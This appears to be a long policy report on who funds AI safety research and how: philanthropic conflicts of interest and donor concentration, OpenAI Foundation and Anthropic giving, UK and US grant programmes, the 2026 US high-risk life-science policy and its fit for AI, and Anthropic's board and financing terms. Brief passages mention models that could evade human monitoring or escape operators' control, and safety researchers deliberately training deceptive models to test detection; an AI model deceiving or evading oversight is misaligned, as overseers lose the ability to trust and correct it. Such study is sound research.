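
Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation relied heavily on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, but did not say whether it had consulted these two. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication.

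The disclosure was unusually frank, and critics have quoted it against the foundation ever since. Disclosure gives readers a reason to look more carefully at a decision, but it doesn't improve the decision. To do that, a foundation can have someone without such ties make it, or pay an outsider to argue against the grant. Either would have been awkward in 2017, when few people knew much about AI safety and many of them knew each other.

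The same people can acquire new conflicts of interest later. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. The recusal addresses the conflict, but the government loses his advice on evaluating models, one of the subjects he knows best.

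### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied about 74 percent of the main philanthropies' AI safety money in 2025. If it had halved its giving, the others would have had to give 2.4 times as much to make up the difference. Its share is estimated to fall to 56 percent in 2026, when the same cut would require the others to give 1.64 times as much, which is still a lot to find at short notice.

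In 2017 the foundation wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget, and that this was less of a problem at OpenAI than at its other grantees in the field. A nonprofit that gets most of its income from one foundation may have to close if that foundation changes its priorities. Its staff also have a reason to be cautious about criticising that foundation's views.

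The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, showed how quickly a donor can disappear. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the FTX Future Fund put large sums in 2022 into organisations and people concerned with the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt that year.

Some recipients had made plans around money that never arrived. Others had to return grants they had already received, because US bankruptcy law sometimes lets those who wind up a failed company reclaim its recent gifts for its creditors. If a nonprofit had spent $600,000 of a $1 million grant on salaries and had to return the full amount, it would need to raise $600,000 from another donor for work it had already done.

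Paying a grant in installments protects the donor from a careless recipient, but it leaves the recipient more exposed if the donor fails. Recipients can reduce that risk a little by keeping reserves and finding a second funder before they hire.

The field as a whole recovered. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" after the Future Fund closed, and by 2025 philanthropies were giving far more to AI safety than the fund ever had. But when a large donor fails, its grantees tend to turn to the largest one left, so this kind of recovery can make a field more dependent on a single foundation.

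### Donors who own part of an AI company

Much of the new money comes from donors whose wealth depends on the price of AI shares. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

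| Donor | Shares held or pledged | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 | $1 billion in grants approved over eight months; hundreds of millions paid |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, or $75 billion at the listing value | Planned |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80 percent of their shares, or $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged |
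| Anthropic's staff | Varies from person to person | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring |

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Its chair, Taylor, announced this in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The resilience programme includes "AI model safety", which the foundation defines as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research to prevent or detect safety problems. Taylor gave no separate sum for it.

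A few months later, the head of the programme wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety would get about $33 million if the money were split equally, but an equal split is only a guess. Even the whole $130 million is little more than half of the $250 million the foundation was expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Either it has approved much more since, or the estimate was too high.

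In the eight months to 4 December, the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has nearly met its promise if approvals count, but not if only payments do. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

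These sums are small compared with the foundation's assets. The head of another Californian foundation called an early round of $40.5 million "embarrassingly small", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation in this sense, but 5 percent of $167 billion would be over $8 billion a year. Because it holds mostly shares, not cash, it would have to sell or borrow against them to give at that rate.

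Anthropic's fund may do little for independent safety research. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company plans to keep its safety and interpretability research in-house and use the fund for other purposes, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. Anthropic will own the fund outright and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

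Anthropic's founders and staff are more likely to fund safety research, since several have close ties to effective altruism. Through a programme for early employees, Anthropic added three dollars to every dollar they donated. Thousands of separate donors would make the field less dependent on one foundation's judgment. But Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits are not counting on the money soon, and that it is unclear which causes these donors will choose.

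### Whether such a donor can fund criticism of the company

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about $140 billion of OpenAI's shares and had rights to more. If a grantee published a finding that lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose $1.4 billion on paper, more than it promised to spend on all its programmes in a year. Its mission is to benefit humanity, so its directors may accept such a loss, but doing so would take determination. The foundation's chair also chairs the company's board, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme that funds independent tests of AI models.

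OpenAI has shown one way to fund research whose findings it might not like. In November 2026 it committed $2 million to an international network that studies AI's effects on children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms prevent the suppression of unwelcome results, which caused much of the bias in drug trials.

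The terms leave OpenAI some say over the subject. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* describes the $2 million contribution as money for shared tools to measure risks and opportunities. Researchers could use these tools to show that ChatGPT harms children, so OpenAI is hardly avoiding criticism by choosing this subject. But the money won't pay for many studies, and the teams know that OpenAI can decline to give more.

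A donor with shares in an AI company could go further by paying the full sum upfront and letting an independent panel choose the recipients. It could also sell some shares and put the proceeds into a separate endowment, as Anthropic's founders and staff could do once they are free to sell. The endowment would keep its value if AI shares fell, whereas a one-third drop in Anthropic's price would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $75 billion. Stan argues more generally that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A serious accident might therefore reduce investigators' funding while giving them more to investigate.

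Donors with shares in OpenAI might well pay for criticism of Anthropic, and vice versa. But neither group has a financial reason to fund research that could hurt both companies, such as a study concluding that the whole industry should slow down. That research needs donors without a large stake in any AI company.

### The charge that safety funders have narrowed the field

Critics also object to what safety philanthropies believe. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people influenced by effective altruism and related ideas had formed a single community that produces its own knowledge about AI and reinforces its own moral convictions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to describe the risk of an intellectual monoculture, in which a small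 group relies on trust and reputation and has an outsized effect on policy.

Their account fits the list of safety grants discussed earlier, in which field-building received more than two-fifths of the money. A student can read the community's books, attend its courses, take its grants and then help choose the next students. Academic disciplines recruit and train new members in a similar way, but usually have more funders and more rival schools of thought.

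Critics also charge that this money displaced research on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), many AI ethics researchers complain that work on existential risk draws funding, students and politicians' attention away from present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "safety" means only preventing catastrophes, funders will automatically give other useful research low priority, and governments will leave out the experts who do it.

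To prove displacement, critics would need to show that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to research on present harms. This is doubtful for much of the money. Donors choosing between AI risk and malaria nets take nothing from research on discrimination when they choose AI risk. Displacement is more plausible for students, ministers' time and conference places, which are limited.

The published research doesn't support the charge very well either. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers, finds that safety research is overtaking ethics research at the main venues, yet few safety papers deal with catastrophic harm. About 37 percent of the papers describe no harm, and none names Black communities. The typical abstract describes what a model does, for instance when someone tricks it into breaking its rules, rather than who gets hurt.

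The share of papers that mention harm to people stayed near 11 percent while the field grew more than thirtyfold. The number of such papers must have grown about thirtyfold as well, so it is hard to say they were displaced. But this research does seem narrow, because it mostly studies models and leaves out the people they affect. Philanthropies can't be the only cause of that narrowness, since companies and universities pay for much of the research and computational papers are cheap to produce.

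Funders' own statements contain some answers to the critics. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that a foundation separate from academia, industry and government might be well placed to reduce the risks of advanced AI. On that view, a foundation should specialise in what others neglect, and its narrow focus is a problem only if everyone else copies it. People who work on AI safety also dispute that they get more than their share of resources.

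The OpenAI Foundation's programmes cover children and jobs as well as alignment. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of the problem. This is a broader scope, though a critic could reply that the same small group of people still decides what counts as a harm.

### What an outsider can check

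Anyone can compare the total a foundation announces with the grants it names. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million and could use any AI tool or none. At about the same time, the latest news of the resilience programme on the foundation's home page was still Zaremba's essay, which named no recipients of the $130 million. The foundation's tax filing for 2025 became public only in December 2026, so the filing that covers its 2026 grants may not be public until late 2027. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, which, unlike a US charity, does not have to publish its grants.

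Reasons are more useful if the funder publishes them before the results are known. The 2017 write-up is a good model here because readers can still compare the hopes it recorded with what happened. It would have been better if it had also listed some decisions that Karnofsky should have been able to change within three years.

Refusals are the best evidence on whether a funder has narrowed the field, and funders seldom publish them. Suppose a foundation funds 20 percent of all proposals but none of the 40 it receives on the present harms of AI. If those proposals had the usual chance of success, all 40 would be rejected only about once in 7,500 times. They might have been worse than the rest, but the result would still need explaining. The foundation could publish the number of applications and awards for each topic without naming anyone it turned down.

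To judge whether a grant involved a conflict of interest, an outsider needs to know who made the final decision, what shares that person held, and who recused themselves. The OpenAI Foundation could publish this for each of its model safety grants, starting with any shares Zaremba still holds in OpenAI.

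## How government agencies choose AI research and attach conditions

A government agency spends taxpayers' money, so it usually has to advertise its competitions, judge applicants by published criteria and open its accounts to auditors. Applicants can sometimes challenge an unfair decision in court. A foundation, by contrast, can reject an applicant without giving a reason and change its priorities at a single board meeting. But an agency has a mandate from voters to decide what the public needs studied, and it can attach the same condition to every award.

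### Changes of government

That mandate can change at an election. The UK government announced about 20 grants in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) on 22 May 2024, six weeks before the governing party lost a general election. The new government kept the scheme, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) later chose 20 projects.

American researchers have had less continuity. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, planned to apply new rules on dangerous pathogens from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025), but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, also lists a term included in new NIH awards since October 2025. It lets the agency end a grant, as far as the law allows, if the grant no longer serves the agency's priorities. A five-year project could therefore lose its funding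 after an election even if the researchers had met every condition.

### Safety programmes in Britain and the United States

AISI's first scheme, the systemic safety grants, paid for research on the institutions and infrastructure around AI rather than on the models. For work on misinformation, AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* ruled out training a model to be more factual but included finding ways to help people trust legitimate content. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the 20 grants were worth up to £200,000 each and about £4 million in total.

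AISI's *Grants* describes a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, and those shortlisted develop a full proposal with an AISI researcher. On AISI's timetable, the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones. It therefore rarely has to recover money from a stalled project, but a small nonprofit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. It also tests for replaceability by asking for research that would not happen without the grant.

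The Alignment Project is much larger. It has £27 million for 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, and OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

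The UK government says an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio leads the Alignment Project, and one of the project's first grants went to his nonprofit, LawZero. He may have had no part in the decision, but neither the government's announcement nor AISI's mentions a recusal. A public funder that wants applicants to trust its competition should publish one.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors unusual freedom to start and stop lines of research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build AI systems with safety guarantees that could be verified mathematically. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the necessary machine learning, and it offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals.

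In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect to choose none of the applicants. He thought AI companies were likely to produce many of the abilities he had meant to pay for. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

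ARIA later dropped its planned second round of applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now builds tools for AI agents to write software with machine-checked proofs, and tests them mainly on cybersecurity. One earlier project interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that the method makes AI safer.

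The cancellation saved about 30 percent of the programme's budget for work that ARIA now thinks is more useful, but the teams had competed for an award that no longer existed. An agency with stricter procedures might have completed the competition and paid for research it no longer believed in.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across most of the sciences, and Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its call for proposals excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. This is a milder version of the rule that Dean and Larsen propose for separating safety research from capabilities research, and its advantage is that reviewers apply it before any money is spent.

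| Programme | Aim | Budget | Selection | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI systemic safety grants | Protect institutions and infrastructure that use AI | About £4 million | Open call to UK-based researchers | 20 projects under way |
| Alignment Project | Keep advanced AI under human control | £27 million | International call, shortlist, expert review | 60 projects; no second round yet |
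| Safeguarded AI | Mathematical guarantees for software and control systems | £59 million | Calls designed by a programme director | Early tools and models; £18 million award cancelled |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Build learning systems that meet safety requirements | $20 million | Peer review | First awards in 2023 |

The table mostly shows what agencies have paid for. The Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the project by its findings.

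### US federal priorities and budgets

The US administration wants more AI research but a smaller research budget overall. AI and quantum computing topped its priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) sets out the priorities for 2028. The White House published it in July 2026 along with a report on reforming American science.

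Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027, the president asked for $3.96 billion, a 55 percent cut, and a House bill from the spring would provide $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The president had also proposed large cuts for 2026, but Congress largely preserved core research funding, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A cut of more than half therefore seems unlikely, though a smaller one is quite possible.

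Protecting AI research while the total budget shrinks would require deeper cuts to other subjects. If NSF spent 10 percent of its $8.75 billion budget on AI and kept that amount intact under the president's request, funding for everything else would fall by 61 percent, from $7.9 billion to $3.1 billion. These cuts could also hurt AI safety research, because it draws on mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

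The new money in the 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. In the 2026 request, the Department of Defense accounted for 62 percent of all proposed federal research and development funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The military's view of what makes AI safe enough could therefore matter more than NSF's.

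The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a safety research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the defence research agency. But the 2027 priorities memo based its case mainly on competition with other countries, warning that "American dominance is not guaranteed".

### The US policy on dangerous life-science research

The strictest safety conditions on US research grants are in biology, where an experiment can make a virus or bacterium more dangerous. Before 2025, funding agencies decided which of their own projects needed special review. The review panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025).

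Trump's order of May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and made agencies suspend similar research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than 14 months and was issued on 20 July 2026.

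The policy bans projects that meet two tests. The project must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of serious damage to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If a project only has the potential for one of the seven outcomes, the government may fund it after review. "Potential" here means that experts would see a more than trivial chance of the outcome.

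The procedure has six steps.

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies the application.
2. If the project may meet a definition, the researcher analyses its risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at the institution. Members must have no conflict of interest.
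3. The agency checks the attestations for proposals it may fund and looks for risky projects that the researchers missed. It then asks for a full assessment and a plan to alter the experiments so that they stay outside the ban.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. The agency takes the final decision.
5. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the research may have entered the banned category, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.
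6. If researchers or institutions break the rules, the agency can withdraw their current funding and bar them from federal life-science money for up to five years.

Institutions must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain money through false statements. If a court treated an entire $2 million grant as the loss, the university would owe $6 million plus penalties. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that reported no risk, so researchers who hide a risk might be caught.

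This is much better than letting agencies choose what to review. The review body is still less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice. Reason points out that a fully independent regulator would need an act of Congress.

Even people who want tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

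The government has kept 40 projects on hold since 2025. About half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some involve antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the projects must wait for NIH's own guidance.

One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The shorter period ended on 17 November 2026, and the longer one ends on 16 January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for the guidance.

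### Whether the same rules would work for AI

An AI review policy could use the same two-part trigger. A project would need review if it might produce a model able to carry out major cyberattacks, evade human monitoring or help someone make a biological weapon, and that model could do serious damage. Most academic projects would meet neither part.

But some of the projects that did would be safety research. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people on purpose, to test whether their methods can detect the deception. A small model of this kind can do little harm, so the second half of the trigger ought to exempt it. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials might stop the research anyway if the wording were vague.

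The amount of compute would be a clearer trigger, since anyone can check it. But it would miss projects that use little compute to modify a powerful existing model, and few academic grants pay for enough compute to reach a high threshold.

Researchers would also find it hard to attest in advance to what a model will be able to do. Dalrymple, who follows the subject professionally, said in 2025 that every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would probably carry over to AI better than the attestation, because it depends on what researchers find. A grant could require researchers to test a model at set points during training and stop if it passed an agreed limit.

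The largest difficulty is that much advanced AI research receives no public money. OpenAI spent more on research in the first quarter of 2026 than the whole US government spent on AI in 2024. Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on possessing and transferring certain pathogens and toxins.

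The 2026 policy partly closes this gap by applying to institutions as well as projects. If a university or company takes any federal money for life-science research, it must screen all its life-science research and report risky private projects once a year. The government could demand the same of AI companies that hold federal research contracts, and would then at least learn about dangerous projects it did not pay for.

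A five-year ban on federal funding would be a much weaker sanction against these AI companies than against universities. The federal government pays for about half of the research at American universities, so few could lose that money for five years unharmed. If federal contracts brought in 2 percent of an AI company's revenue, the ban would cost it about a tenth of one year's sales, which it might accept to keep a valuable model.

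The policy places few restrictions on AI. It exempts purely computational research, even when that research produces a design for a new pathogen, unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The review begins when someone proposes to make the pathogen in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for now, the White House will only convene a group to monitor AI's use in biology.

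A 90-day review would take longer than AISI's whole Challenge Fund process, from first application to decision. The total delay to research would depend on how many projects triggered a review. By Stanford HAI's count, US agencies made about 1,860 AI-related grants a year between 2013 and 2024. If 5 percent of them triggered a review, 93 projects would each wait 90 days, adding up to 23 project-years of delay every year. If 0.5 percent did, the total would be about two project-years. The government should therefore put more effort into defining the trigger precisely than into speeding up reviews.

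A long pause would be worse in AI than in most of biology. The tuberculosis projects will still be useful when they resume, but ARIA's £18 million project lost much of its purpose before anyone had won the award. Companies that don't need federal grants would also keep working during a pause, so a rule that applies only to grants could slow independent safety researchers more than the developers they study.

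For these reasons, copying the life-science policy in full would be a poor way to control advanced AI. A narrow version still makes sense for the few publicly funded projects that could create dangerous abilities, since the government should not fund those without reviewing the risks. Limits on the companies' own research would need legislation.

### Ethics review in Europe and China

The European Union reviews far more projects than the US policy covers, but less severely. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, has about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. Every applicant must complete an ethics self-assessment. Ethics experts help the European Commission, the EU's executive, screen proposals, and those with serious or complex issues get a fuller assessment. The Commission can add requirements to the grant agreement, check on the project while it runs, and reject or end research it finds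 unacceptable.

The form's section on AI includes questions about whether a system could discriminate against people, influence human decisions or form part of a weapon. These questions suit a hospital that wants to test a diagnostic tool on patients. They would be less useful for judging whether a more capable model could escape its operators' control, and a reviewer would have to rely largely on the applicant's own account. Horizon Europe bans funding for a few kinds of research, such as human reproductive cloning, but it does not ban funding for any kind of AI research as such.

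Europe's approach is practical because the Commission does most of the review while preparing the grant. Applicants lose little time, and nobody has to decide beforehand which fields are dangerous. The review matters more because the EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The Commission could fairly easily add questions about dangerous abilities and send the few worrying answers to specialists.

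China applies its ethics rules to AI research regardless of who funds it, whereas researchers in the United States can avoid grant conditions by using private money. China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover companies as well as universities. Institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. Outside experts must conduct a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Reviewing these algorithms also helps the government control political speech.

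### Whether agencies should choose directions at all

The economic argument for publicly funding AI safety research is that most of the benefits go to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a study costs $5 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which $4 million would have fallen on the company best able to do the study. The company will refuse, although the study is worth ten times its cost to the public. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, makes a related point in a UK government announcement, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

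The argument doesn't cover all safety research. The same announcement describes alignment as a way to overcome lack of trust, one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. To that extent, AI companies have good reason to fund it themselves. Agencies should concentrate on what companies will not pay for, such as research on AI's effects on public institutions, or tests whose results might embarrass a developer. ARIA applied this reasoning when it dropped research that it expected companies to do anyway.

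The chemist Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that governments should not direct research at all. He thought scientists make the best progress when each chooses a problem in light of what others have found, and that no central authority knows enough to choose for them. ARIA's experience gives his argument some support. An expert with a large budget and a carefully reasoned plan misjudged how quickly the field would move, and ARIA had to abandon much of the plan.

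The White House shares some of this distrust of committees. Its *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes proposals to support individual scientists over established institutions and to depend less on slow consensus peer review. But these proposals would mostly change who chooses the research. The report comes with the memo in which the White House tells agencies which subjects to favour.

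Polanyi's argument is strongest when a government chooses no subjects. A government that has made AI its top priority has already chosen a direction. If it then doesn't mention safety, it leaves the balance between safety and capabilities to the applicants, many of whom hope to work for AI companies or use their computers.

An agency can respect Polanyi's point by naming a problem and leaving the methods open. The Alignment Project did this fairly well, and its first grants went to economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. An agency could also reserve a fifth of its safety budget for proposals outside its published topics, so that researchers who think it has overlooked a danger could apply for money to investigate.

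## How investors influence the priorities of AI companies

Government agencies publish the rules of their funding competitions, but investors mostly negotiate in private, so outsiders seldom see the contracts that would show investors' influence. Anthropic had to publish many of its contracts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits in the filing, including an investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

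Contracts show what investors are entitled to do, but not what they achieve by persuasion or threats. This informal influence may have mattered more than contractual rights when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

### How to read an investor's rights

An investor's influence over an AI company depends most on who elects the directors, because they appoint the chief executive and can replace him. It also depends on which decisions need the investor's approval, what information the investor receives, and what has to happen before it makes its next payment. A threat to withhold money works only if the company needs the money.

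The National Venture Capital Association publishes a model investors' rights agreement that US start-ups and their investors can adapt. The most common terms in such agreements, according to NVCA (2025), are information rights, registration rights and rights of first offer. Registration rights help investors sell their shares to the public. A right of first offer lets them buy part of any new share issue before outsiders do. For example, an investor who owns 5 percent of a company that issues $1 billion in new shares could buy $50 million of them and keep the same percentage.

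None of these terms gives an investor control over research. Information rights come closest, but they usually cover accounts and budgets, so an investor that wants to see safety test results has to negotiate for them.

Some investors also get a say in particular decisions. Before Anthropic's listing, holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one of its seven directors. That director was Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes an earlier version of the company's charter that required certain matters to be approved by either 61 percent of the directors or the preferred holders' director. Four of seven directors are only 57 percent, so the four whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects could not have decided those matters alone. The list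 of matters was in a secret agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether it included any decisions about safety.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, and they largely separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
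| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

An investor that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have just under 5 percent of the votes on general matters. A business partner with a much larger holding of Class N shares would normally have none. According to Anthropic, Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer could vote.

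The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The venture investors have therefore lost the seat they used to control. Razavi was still a director in late October, but the founders can now replace her.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a limit on the trust's power. One of the four directors the trust chooses is a "designated" director. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the committee blocks the trust's candidate and the employees support the committee, the trust will have chosen only three directors, the same number as the founders.

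This arrangement protects Anthropic equally from investors who want it to release models sooner and investors who want more testing. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in October were a global health specialist, a former head of the US central bank, a national security expert and a physicist.

The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee. But it is unclear who would decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave that decision to the board.

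Ordinary shareholders may find it hard to change the board even after the founders leave. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. Shareholders could then need up to three years to replace all the directors they are entitled to elect.

Anthropic's listing lets many more investors sue over the company's public purpose, but such a suit would be hard to win. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is expensive.

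### Payments that depend on revenue and chips

Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom supply Anthropic with both money and computing power. According to Rijo, their terms depend on chip deliveries and Anthropic's revenue. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding milestones are measured in units of computing capacity.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and had another $15 billion available under a financing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google could also buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the price set for the public sale, which would reduce what Google still had to provide under a linked financing agreement. Anthropic's filing reported no such purchase as of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10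 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), but Anthropic had not yet set the price.

Under its agreement, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for leased equipment. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent. On $10 billion of notes, the difference would be $400 million in the first year. A lender could charge a higher rate in the same way when a developer misses a safety test.

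Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding, the capacity units for Amazon's, and several of the prices at which notes turn into shares. US rules let a company omit information that it treats as confidential and that is not material, meaning not important to investors.

None of the payment terms Rijo describes depends on safety. The redacted passages could contain a safety condition, but this seems fairly unlikely. Anthropic redacted the revenue figures but still disclosed that there were revenue targets, and it would be difficult to argue that a safety test controlling billions of dollars was immaterial. Confirming this would require reading all five financing agreements clause by clause, and the redactions would still leave some doubt.

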